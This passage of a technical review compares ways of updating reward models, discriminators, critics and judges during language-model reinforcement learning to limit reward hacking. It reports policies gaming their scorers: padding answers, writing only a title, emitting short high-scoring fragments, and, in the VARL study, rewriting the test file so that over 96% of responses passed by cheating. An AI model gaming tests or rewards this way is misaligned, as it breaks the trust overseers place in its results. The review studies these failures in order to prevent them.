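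This scorer starts out identical to the reference model, so every token reward is initially zero. If the scorer were frozen, those rewards would stay at zero and the policy would train on the program's verdict alone. When Cui and colleagues ran this as a baseline, the policy averaged 36.9% on seven mathematics and programming tests after 240 steps, compared with 41.0% when the scorer was updated. Updating made the scorer useful, but the difference is not evidence about exploitation, because a policy cannot exploit a reward that is always zero.

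Cui and colleagues also tested whether to update the reward model before or after it scores each batch. By default, it scores a batch and then learns from it. Updating it first made it more accurate but hardly changed the policy's training results, so a delay of one step seems to do little harm.

PRIME's frozen scorer may be easier to exploit than an ordinary reward model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites findings that rewards based on probability ratios can generalise worse when the responses change, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the wording. PRIME also needs tasks whose outcomes a program can check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as suitable only for outcomes that are right or wrong, although Cui and colleagues also used the fraction of tests a program passed.

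### Treating the newer response as the better one

Most requests to a language model have no answer that a program can check. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to retrain the reward model on such requests without new human labels. The method first trains the policy using the current reward model. For each prompt, it then takes one response from the policy before this training and one from the policy after it, and trains the reward model to prefer the newer response.

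The labels thus rest on the assumption that training improved the policy. This assumption is usually reasonable early in training but fails once reward hacking sets in. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers and the policy learns to pad. The newer responses will be longer, so retraining the reward model to prefer them will make it overrate length even more.

Mutual-Taught has two safeguards against bad labels. It discards a pair if the current reward model rates the older response much higher. It also saves several versions of the policy during training and keeps the one that most often beats the previous policy, stopping if none wins at least 60% of the time. But both checks rely on the reward model, and an exploit by definition scores well on it, so an exploit would pass both.

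Two other features probably do more to limit drift. Each retraining starts from the original reward model, and the data include comparisons of earlier responses labelled by that model. When Shi and colleagues left these comparisons out, the reward model became slightly less accurate.

Mutual-Taught reports results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. All its AlpacaEval 2 figures given here are corrected for response length. After two policy updates, with the reward model retrained once between them, the policy had a win rate of 54.1%. A policy trained with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three updates.

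This comparison is not matched, since the Mutual-Taught policy already led by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first update, before any retraining of the reward model. Something else in the procedure, perhaps the choice among saved versions, must account for that early lead.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues better isolated the reward model's effect by using three versions of it to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, in a single round of DPO. The policy won 42.0% of comparisons when trained with the original reward model, 45.5% with the version retrained once and 46.8% with the version retrained twice. Retraining therefore made the reward model more useful. This doesn't show that retraining made it harder to exploit, because a single round of training gives another policy little opportunity to exploit it.

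The retrained reward model also improved on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgements, from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of the net gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation may occur if the iterations continue without limit.

### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also retrain the reward model without outside labels. An ordinary reward model reads only the text of a response, but in their method, R2M, the reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy network computes internally as it processes the text. They found that the hidden states of two responses tend to be more alike when the responses have the same preference label, which suggests that the states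 carry information about quality.

R2M adds a small network that combines the hidden states with the reward model's representation of the text. The hidden states have zero weight at first, and their weight increases during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this network and the final layer that produces the score.

R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. In each group of responses to a prompt, it labels the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one. This pair is the least likely to be in the wrong order, but if an exploit scores highest, R2M will label it as the better response.

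The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The dialogue columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives win rates for summaries of forum posts.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
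| Final layer retrained, no hidden states | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, no retraining | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| Hidden states and retraining (R2M) | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best on all three tasks, but it also has extra inputs, so comparing it with the frozen reward model does not isolate the effect of retraining. The run that retrained only the final layer is a cleaner test. It gained one to three points on dialogue but lost more than eight on summaries. Huang and colleagues say the gains on dialogue were small because the reward model was learning from labels it had made itself. They do not discuss the loss on summaries, which suggests that such labels can also make results worse.

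Using hidden states without retraining the reward model gave worse results than not using them, and replacing them with random noise gave similar results. R2M's gains therefore required both the hidden states and the retraining. The retrained reward models were also more accurate on held-out preference comparisons, at 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model.

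Policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and still won more comparisons. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model resisted exploitation. They may be right, but they measured win rates only at the end of training. Without scores from an independent judge during training, we can't tell whether quality had peaked and begun to fall.

### A judge that shares the policy's weights

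The policy can also act as its own judge, so every policy update also changes the judge. Without any other guidance, the judge would produce a self-computed reward, with the risks described in the previous section. Developers can anchor its judgments by also training the model on tasks with known answers.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train one model on three kinds of data at once:

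- On mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the model's answers.
- On preference data, the model scores several existing responses, and its reward depends on how well its ranking agrees with the known one.
- On open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and then scores them itself. These scores serve as the rewards.

Only the last kind of reward comes from the policy. For preference data, the reward is the share of pairs the model ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. If the known order is A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a reward of about 0.33. The model trains only on problems and preference data for the first 100 steps, so that it learns to judge before its judgements are used as rewards.

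Qwen2.5-7B trained with URPO won 44.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 35.7% on a set of mathematics tests. Trained with a separate, frozen reward model, it scored 42.2% and 32.7%. It won 41.6% of the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before either kind of training, so both methods improved its responses to open-ended instructions only modestly. With a different frozen reward model, one that outputs a single number, its win rate fell to 36.4%. This could be a sign of exploitation, but Lu and colleagues do not investigate it.

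The control with a frozen reward model differs from URPO in more than the freezing. Lu and colleagues trained the control's separate reward model on the preference data, but URPO's policy also learned from those data directly. A better control would freeze a copy of the URPO model after its first 100 steps and use that copy as the judge for the rest of the run.

The URPO model's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on preference data. Without it, the model scored only 62.4% on RewardBench, compared with 57.2% for the untrained model. With preference data but no checkable problems, it scored 84.7%. With both but no open-ended instructions, it scored 85.2%, compared with 83.6% for the separate reward model. The version that scored 85.2% never trained on its own judgements, so its gain came from the outside labels, although Lu and colleagues present its score as evidence that the model becomes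 a better judge while it learns to respond.

Written criteria can also guide a judge. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, the developers of the Kimi K2 language model used explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation when training the policy. Some systems, such as EvoRubrics, let the criteria change too, by training the model that writes them together with the policy. Fixed criteria limit what a changing judge can reward, although the judge still decides whether a response meets them. Criteria that change with the policy are no longer an independent check unless something else, such as human preferences, constrains them.

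## What happens when the scorer is trained as the policy's opponent?

A scorer acts as the policy's opponent if it trains to tell the policy's responses from better ones, or to find mistakes in them, while the policy trains to make this harder. In one matched experiment, a policy trained with a frozen discriminator padded its answers to more than twice their original length, and refitting the discriminator prevented this. But removing length from the discriminator's inputs worked about as well, even when the discriminator stayed frozen. Refitting is therefore most valuable against flaws developers have not found. Even with repeated refitting, a scorer can fail if it lacks the information to tell good responses from bad ones.

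### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The approach comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), in which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed a way to imitate an expert without writing a reward by hand. Their method, GAIL, alternates between two steps:

1. Train a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the policy's.
2. Train the policy with a reward that rises with the discriminator's confidence that an action came from the expert.

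The policy gets the most reward when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the expert's, so their training objectives are opposed. In theory, if the discriminator can detect any difference between the two behaviors, training reaches equilibrium when the policy behaves exactly like the expert and the discriminator does no better than chance.

GAIL scores each action separately, which for a language model would mean a reward for every token. Wiliński and colleagues instead give the whole response a single reward, log D, where D is the estimated chance that the response is a demonstration. GAIL uses −log(1 − D). Raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.61 to GAIL's reward but only 0.59 to theirs, while lowering D from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts 0.59 from GAIL's reward and 1.61 from theirs. The log D reward therefore mostly pushes the policy away from responses that are recognisably its own.

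### A frozen and a refitted discriminator

Wiliński and colleagues tested their method, PARED, on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, which used eight features of a response: its length, five numbers describing its topic, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. Some runs started from the Instruct model, and others started from a copy that had already been trained to reproduce the demonstrations directly, through supervised fine-tuning.

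The frozen and online runs used the same features and the same procedure for first fitting the discriminator. In the online runs, Wiliński and colleagues then refitted it for every new batch of responses. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to recent policy responses and the matching demonstrations.

They tracked the discriminator with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen policy response. A perfect discriminator has an AUC of 1, and one that can only guess has an AUC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the discriminator usually rates the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations.

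With the frozen discriminator, the fine-tuned policy's mean response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, so a demonstration outscored a policy response in about 8 of every 100 random pairs. With the refitted discriminator, the mean length ended at 648 tokens and the AUC at about 0.54.

The frozen discriminator's formula shows why longer answers received higher rewards. If ℓ is the length in tokens divided by 2,048, length added 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² to the adult discriminator's log-odds that a response was a demonstration. Increasing the length from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises this sum by about 2.36, which multiplies the odds by more than 10. The formula also had terms that combined length with the other features, so the full effect varied from response to response.

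Wiliński and colleagues measured quality by having a separate language model compare each policy's responses with those of the original Instruct model. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they excluded pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed. The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of the remaining comparisons before any reinforcement learning. Training with the frozen discriminator lowered this win rate to 58.1%, while training with the refitted one raised it to 85.8%. In direct comparisons between these two policies, the one trained with refitting won 84.2% of the time.

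The fine-tuned policy was an unusually hard case for a frozen discriminator. Its responses were already slightly longer than the demonstrations on average, so there was no good reason to reward extra length. The AUC was only 0.52 at the start of the online run, which means the discriminator had little real difference to reward. Wiliński and colleagues note that the signal necessarily weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations. But a frozen discriminator keeps its initial weights, and the policy could learn whatever those weights happened to reward over 1,250 updates.

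Refitting showed no large benefit in the runs from the Instruct model, the other of the two starting points. The AUC started at 0.83 in these runs, so the discriminator had plenty of real differences to learn from, and the policy did not pad its answers even when the discriminator was frozen. The win rate was 67.0% with the frozen discriminator and 72.1% with refitting. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with refitting won 53.4% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a difference.

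### Removing the flaw by hand

Wiliński and colleagues also ran the experiment without length among the features. The table shows win rates against the Instruct model.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Instruct | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

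When the discriminator ignored length, refitting it changed the result by about one point, well within the margin of error. The fine-tuned policy did nearly as well with a frozen discriminator that ignored length (83.7%) as with a refitted one that included it (85.8%). When training started from the Instruct model, the frozen discriminator without length did 11 points better than the refitted one with length.

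The judge assessed the policies with and without length in separate batches, and Wiliński and colleagues advise comparing results only within a batch. However, a model fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations scored 57.9% in one batch and 58.0% in the other, so the batches are unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. Repairing a known flaw can apparently match or beat continual refitting.

The repair was possible because the discriminator is a short formula with named inputs, so the weight on length can be found and removed, whereas a neural reward model has no separate weight for length. Once length is removed, the discriminator can no longer limit how long answers get. This may have raised the win rates, because judges of this kind sometimes prefer longer answers, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences may account for part of their measured gain. A preference for longer answers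 could explain why dropping length raised the Instruct-start result from 72.1% to 84.6% even with refitting.

Refitting did not always make the policy more like the demonstrations. When training started from the Instruct model, a measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations fell by 69%. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the same measure roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate rose. The policy's improvement after fine-tuning must therefore have come from something other than a closer overall match. The features also omit many qualities, such as factual accuracy, so a false statement affects the reward only if it changes the helpfulness or harmlessness score.

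The method's advantage over simpler rewards depended on the model. For Qwen, rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator, lowered the fine-tuned policy's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. For Gemma 3 4B, the same reward raised the win rate from 50.1% to 75.9%, while training against the refitted discriminator raised it to 61.8%. These win rates come from a single judge, and their margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

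### A discriminator combined with a flawed verifier

Demonstrations can also correct a reward that comes from somewhere else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a discriminator with a verifier, a program that checks whether a response is correct. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

reward = V · D

where V is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's output, as before. Failing responses earn nothing, however much they resemble the demonstrations. Among passing responses, those that look like demonstrations earn more.

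Damani and colleagues tested this on a task where cheating is easy. The policy receives an arithmetic puzzle, a blank solution file and a file containing the test, and it must return both files. It should solve the puzzle and leave the test alone, but the verifier runs whatever test file comes back, so a policy can pass by rewriting the test. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they first fine-tuned on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 10% of those demonstrations included cheating.

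When the verifier alone supplied the reward, more than 96% of the policy's responses passed only by cheating. With VARL, that share fell to 1%. The share of puzzles the policy really solved rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the untampered test.

A KL penalty did not prevent the cheating at either strength tried, 0.001 or 0.01. A rough calculation shows that the penalty was too small compared with the reward of 1 for passing the test. If the fine-tuned model cheated in 1% of its responses, a policy that always cheated the same way would make those responses 100 times as likely. At β = 0.01, the penalty for each response would be 0.01 · log 100, or about 0.05.

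Multiplying the verifier's and discriminator's scores also worked better here than adding them. Suppose cheating responses always pass the verifier, for a score of 1, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If the discriminator gives cheating responses 0.05 and honest ones 0.6, multiplication gives average rewards of 0.05 for cheating and 0.12 for honest attempts, while addition gives 1.05 and 0.8. On a separate bug-fixing task, the two versions performed similarly, probably because the verifier and discriminator rarely disagreed about which responses were good.

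The timing of the cheating suggests that updating the discriminator mattered. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the response. An ideal discriminator would do the same. If half of the policy's passing responses cheated and 10% of the demonstrations did, it would give a cheating response a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

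The same formula does not explain why cheating fell as far as 1%. If the policy cheated as often as the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would score both kinds of response at 0.5, so it would not penalize cheating at 10%. Perhaps the discriminator could distinguish the policy's way of cheating from o4-mini's. Cheating may also have become too rare in the policy's samples for training to reinforce it.

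VARL's experiments did not include a frozen discriminator, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from updating. A discriminator frozen early would have trained on a policy that seldom cheated, so it might never have learned to penalise cheating. This is a plausible argument for updating, but a control run is needed to test it.

Constantly updating the scorer did not solve the problem of length. Damani and colleagues also trained a policy to write stories, and used another language model to verify whether each story was better than a human one. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the discriminator instead read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. As in PARED, choosing better inputs fixed a flaw in the scorer.

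With these inputs, VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better on that measure but made the stories more uniform. More than half of the stories from verifier-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

### A critic that searches for mistakes

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find one likely mistake in each of the policy's responses. For a biography, the critic picks a statement it predicts is false, and a separate validator checks the statement against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes an input it predicts will make the program fail, and the validator compares the program's output with a reference solution's. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

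This saves work because the validator checks one claim instead of all of them. The critic also never sets the score, so a frozen critic cannot directly overrate a bad response. But it can keep checking for the same kinds of mistake, and the policy can then exploit this by making other kinds and still earning the reward.

Wu and colleagues compared a frozen critic with a trained one on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B. In a third run, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

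| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic's policy had a slightly higher share of correct facts, the study's main measure, but the difference is too small to matter because the trained critic's result varied by about 1.6 points between random seeds. Wu and colleagues call the frozen critic's advantage superficial because its policy achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. The trained critic's policy gave 3.81 more correct facts per biography, but also 1.07 more incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false statement does.

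Training with random verdicts did not improve the policy. Even a well-trained opponent does not help if the verdicts carry no useful information.

On programming tasks, the trained critic did only slightly better than the frozen one. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. According to Wu and colleagues, the frozen critic kept proposing small variations on earlier tests, and the policy learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

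On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the policy scored 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the trained critic. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the two critics' results differ by two problems. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead of a Qwen model, the policy with the trained critic also scored 92.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that adapting the critic is essential for preventing reward hacking. The falling detection rate is good evidence that a frozen critic loses its usefulness, but the benchmark scores do not show that this harmed the policy much within a few rounds.

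### A critic that predicts the verdict

The sharpest difference between a frozen and an updated scorer appears in a study whose critic is not meant to be the policy's opponent. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) study a language model that starts from random numbers, refines them over many steps into a representation of the whole response, and converts that representation into words only at the end, rather than writing one token at a time. Their critic takes a partly refined response as input and predicts the probability that a verifier will accept the final version.

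The policy uses the critic more directly than GRPO uses a reward. GRPO can exploit an error in the reward only after sampling a response that triggers it. Here, training calculates which small changes to the half-finished response would raise the critic's prediction and adjusts the policy to make them. If the critic has an error nearby, these adjustments can move the policy directly toward it.

Han and colleagues tested several critics on Game24, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The policy solved 44.0% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning. Except where the table shows otherwise, they refitted only each critic's output layers, using the verifier's verdicts on the latest policy's responses.

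| Critic during training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output layers refitted | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Nothing refitted | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Whole critic refitted | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Output layers refitted, part of the input missing | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Output layers refitted, main network not adapted to the task | 51.7% | 13.4% |

The first two critics were identical when training began, and their predictions correlated at 0.93 with the verifier's verdicts. Without any refitting, the critic's predicted probability that the policy's responses would pass rose to almost 1, while the share that passed fell to zero. This agrees with Cooper's result for reward models, where high accuracy before training did not prevent a frozen scorer from being exploited.

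The last two rows show that refitting alone did not prevent collapse. These critics predicted the verdicts less well from the start, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65. Their policies improved briefly and then collapsed, even though the critics kept learning from new verdicts. The version that refitted the whole critic network stayed stable but gained much less. The experiment covers one small model (105 million parameters) on a puzzle with an exact verifier.

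### How far better labels can take a weak scorer

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested what refitting can achieve when the scorer is very simple. In their first experiment, a search procedure replaced the policy and looked for short programs, built from six arithmetic operations, that reproduced eight input-output examples. The true reward was the share of examples a program got right.

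The learned scorer never ran the programs. It predicted the true reward from how often each operation, and each pair of neighbouring operations, appeared. At every step, the search tried 16 small changes to its current program and moved to the one with the highest score. After 250 steps, the average true reward depended strongly on the scorer:

- With a frozen scorer, it was 0.178. The search had settled on an overrated program within about 15 steps.
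- With a scorer refitted every 25 steps, it was 0.297. Each refit used the true results of 25 programs that the search had recently visited.
- With a sound scorer, which ran every program, it was 0.869.

Refitting raised the true reward by two-thirds but left it at about a third of what the sound scorer achieved. By the end, the refitted scorer slightly underrated the programs that the search found, instead of overrating them. But it is hard to predict what a program does from counts of its operations, so the scorer could not guide the search to the right answer. The sound scorer also had far more information, since it ran about 4,000 programs per search, compared with 250 for the refits.

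A larger replication, with ten operations and three kinds of search, mostly confirmed the benefit of refitting. One search was designed to model the refitting process and move to kinds of program that the scorer had not yet been trained on. It still reached a higher true reward against the refitted scorer (0.279) than against the frozen one (0.206).

With the original search method, refitting did not help, scoring 0.207 compared with 0.211 without it. Reddy and Karmakar found that the search had stalled because it kept comparing new programs with a score from before the refit. When they corrected this, refitting scored 0.282, compared with 0.211 without it, but they made the correction after seeing the original result.

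They also ran the comparison with a language model and GRPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained for 400 steps on Python problems, with a simple scorer that judged programs by their surface features. Two runs refitted this scorer every 25 steps on 10% of the recent responses. One took its labels from real test results, and the other from a language model acting as judge. A fourth run dropped the learned scorer and used the test results as the reward for every response.

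| Reward in training | Average score at the end | True reward at the end | Best true reward during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every response | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen scorer, the policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but almost never worked. Refitting the scorer on the judge's labels recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of refitting it on test results, even though those labels were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both updating the scorer and the quality of the labels therefore seem to matter. Running the tests on a tenth of the responses gave 86% of the true reward that came from running them on every response.

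These figures come from one run of each kind. Exploitation can't explain all of the decline from the best scores, because the policy trained directly on test results also fell, from 0.687 to 0.460, although its reward had no gap to exploit. Some of the best 25-step periods may have contained easier problems, but the policy trained with the frozen scorer fell to 0.063, which is much too large a drop for that alone to explain.

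Reddy and Karmakar had also predicted that the scorer's errors on newly tested responses would be a warning sign of exploitation during training. But across 15 refits, the size of these errors was almost uncorrelated with the gap between the score and the true reward (rank correlation 0.06).

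## Can a scorer be corrected during training without retraining it?

Developers can correct a scorer during training without changing its weights, by subtracting penalties from its score or by rewriting the instructions it follows. In several experiments, this kept the policy improving for longer than a fixed scorer did, although updated criteria have not always beaten fixed ones. These methods can discourage an exploit only after it appears in the policy's responses and another model recognises it.

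### How Dynalize turns a pattern into a penalty

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues introduced a method called Dynalize in October 2026, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. It keeps a frozen reward model and subtracts a fixed amount for each undesirable behaviour on a list:

reward = r − λ · (number of listed behaviours found in the response)

Here r is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. The list changes as the policy does:

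1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores and the current list.
2. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average, because training is reinforcing those. It describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single response.
3. A candidate survives only if the flaw appeared for at least two prompts and no listed penalty already covers it. Each review adds at most one penalty.
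4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses in a step triggers it.

In a counselling experiment, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when training used only the reward model. With Dynalize, the share grew the same way until a penalty covering such openings took effect.

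A penalty removes the incentive to use an opening only if it is larger than the amount the opening adds to the reward model's score. With a penalty of 0.5, an opening that adds 0.3 leaves the policy with a net loss of 0.2, but one that adds 0.8 still leaves a gain of 0.3. Baldo and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without its usual rescaling, but rescaling would not change which response scores higher.

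### Results in counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

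| Task | Reward in training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the reward model gave a higher score to the policy that did worse on the benchmark. Stopping early would not have eliminated the difference, since even the best checkpoint trained without penalties scored lower on the benchmark than the final checkpoint trained with them. The Dynalize policies also declined from their peaks, but by a little over a third as much as the others.

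GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so its scores might have favoured policies trained with those penalties. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found similar or larger advantages for Dynalize late in training (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2). Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing.

Over the two runs, Dynalize found 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for creative writing. Without the penalties, the counselling policy ended up showing an average of more than four of the 20 penalised patterns per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The creative-writing policy trained without penalties used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Some patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly. Training on several turns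 of conversation at a time did not prevent the decline either.

None of these experiments included a run with a fixed list of penalties, so the gains could come partly from having any sensible penalties at all, not just from updating them.

### A reward model retrained on its known exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploits with example responses, which look like good material for repairing the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples, each pair containing two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty.

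The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy trained on the new model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a policy will probably find new flaws after developers correct the old ones. But the two lists overlap. Both include "stacked multi-part questions", under that name, as well as restating the patient's words at length and offering a menu of possible answers. The new reward model apparently still rewarded some of the behaviours that the extra pairs were meant to discourage.

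Retraining helped more in several experiments described earlier. The differences suggest some explanations, but these are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

The labels seem the most likely cause. In the simulation of iterated RLHF by Wolf and colleagues, a gold model compared the new responses on overall quality. In this case, the old reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so its other errors could pass into the new labels. Many pairs may also have added little information. If the percentile was calculated among responses to the same prompt, a response from the top quarter would outscore a randomly chosen one about 88% of the time. The old reward model would then have ranked most of the pairs correctly already, unless the penalised responses scored unusually well.

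The frequency of retraining is another plausible cause. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model once, then froze it for the whole next run. Cooper and PARED updated their scorers at every step, and some exploitation remained even after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes repeatedly fine-tuning the reward model on judgements that agree with checked outcomes. The counselling result is therefore good evidence against relying on a single repair, but weak evidence against continual retraining.

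A shortage of new data is a less likely explanation, since Wolf and colleagues added only 1,000 comparisons per round. Still, the original examples outnumbered the new pairs by two to one, which may have weakened the new pairs' effect.

Test accuracy barely changed, but Cooper's results showed that it is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit a reward model. A more useful test would measure accuracy on new pairs in which one response contains a known exploit.

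### Rewriting the judge's instructions

When the scorer is a language model following a written prompt, developers can change the prompt instead of adding penalties. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) automates this with Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). A second language model periodically reads the scorer's current prompt and a sample of tasks, responses and scores. It looks for scoring mistakes, proposes new criteria or finer scales for each sampled case, and merges the proposals into one new prompt.

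In one case, the policy responded to a request for an essay with a message saying it was ready and asking for the instructions. The judge scored this 3 out of 5. The second model flagged that there was no essay to score and proposed a criterion that would give no points to an off-topic or far too short response.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write essays, with 40 prompt revisions over about 26,000 tasks. GPT-4o then compared essays from the policies. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

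| Judge's prompt during training | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
| Fixed, simple initial prompt | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, refined beforehand by GPT-4o | 970 | 1050 |
| Rewritten during training (MPO) | 1168 | 1244 |

With the larger judge and the experts' prompt, the policy learned to write only a title, which often earned 4 or 5 points. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed. The simple fixed prompt did not cause this collapse, so a more detailed prompt is not necessarily safer. MPO's policies also sometimes wrote only a title or responded in Chinese, but later revisions corrected both problems.

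MPO even beat a fixed prompt that researchers had refined over more than 60 training runs, by 1064 to 1003 with the larger judge. However, MPO changed the scale of the reward as well as the criteria. The initial prompt allowed at most 5 points, while the criteria in the final one add up to 125, and Kim, Park and colleagues trained on the raw totals. If β stayed the same, the KL penalty restrained the MPO policies much less by the end. The team also did not train a new policy with MPO's final prompt fixed from the start, which would have separated the value of a better prompt from the value of changing the prompt during training.

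The benefit was smaller or less clear on other tasks. On mathematics, MPO reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 48.8% and 49.3% for two fixed prompts. On legislation, the policy trained with MPO produced summaries closer to human-written ones than the policies trained with fixed prompts did, but GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the fixed prompt that GPT-4o had helped refine.

### Rubrics drawn from current responses

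A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long, cited reports. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. During training, the language model compares the policy's latest responses and adds criteria for strengths or faults that the rubric misses. The rubric stays short because it keeps only a limited number of the added criteria, those on which the responses' scores vary most.

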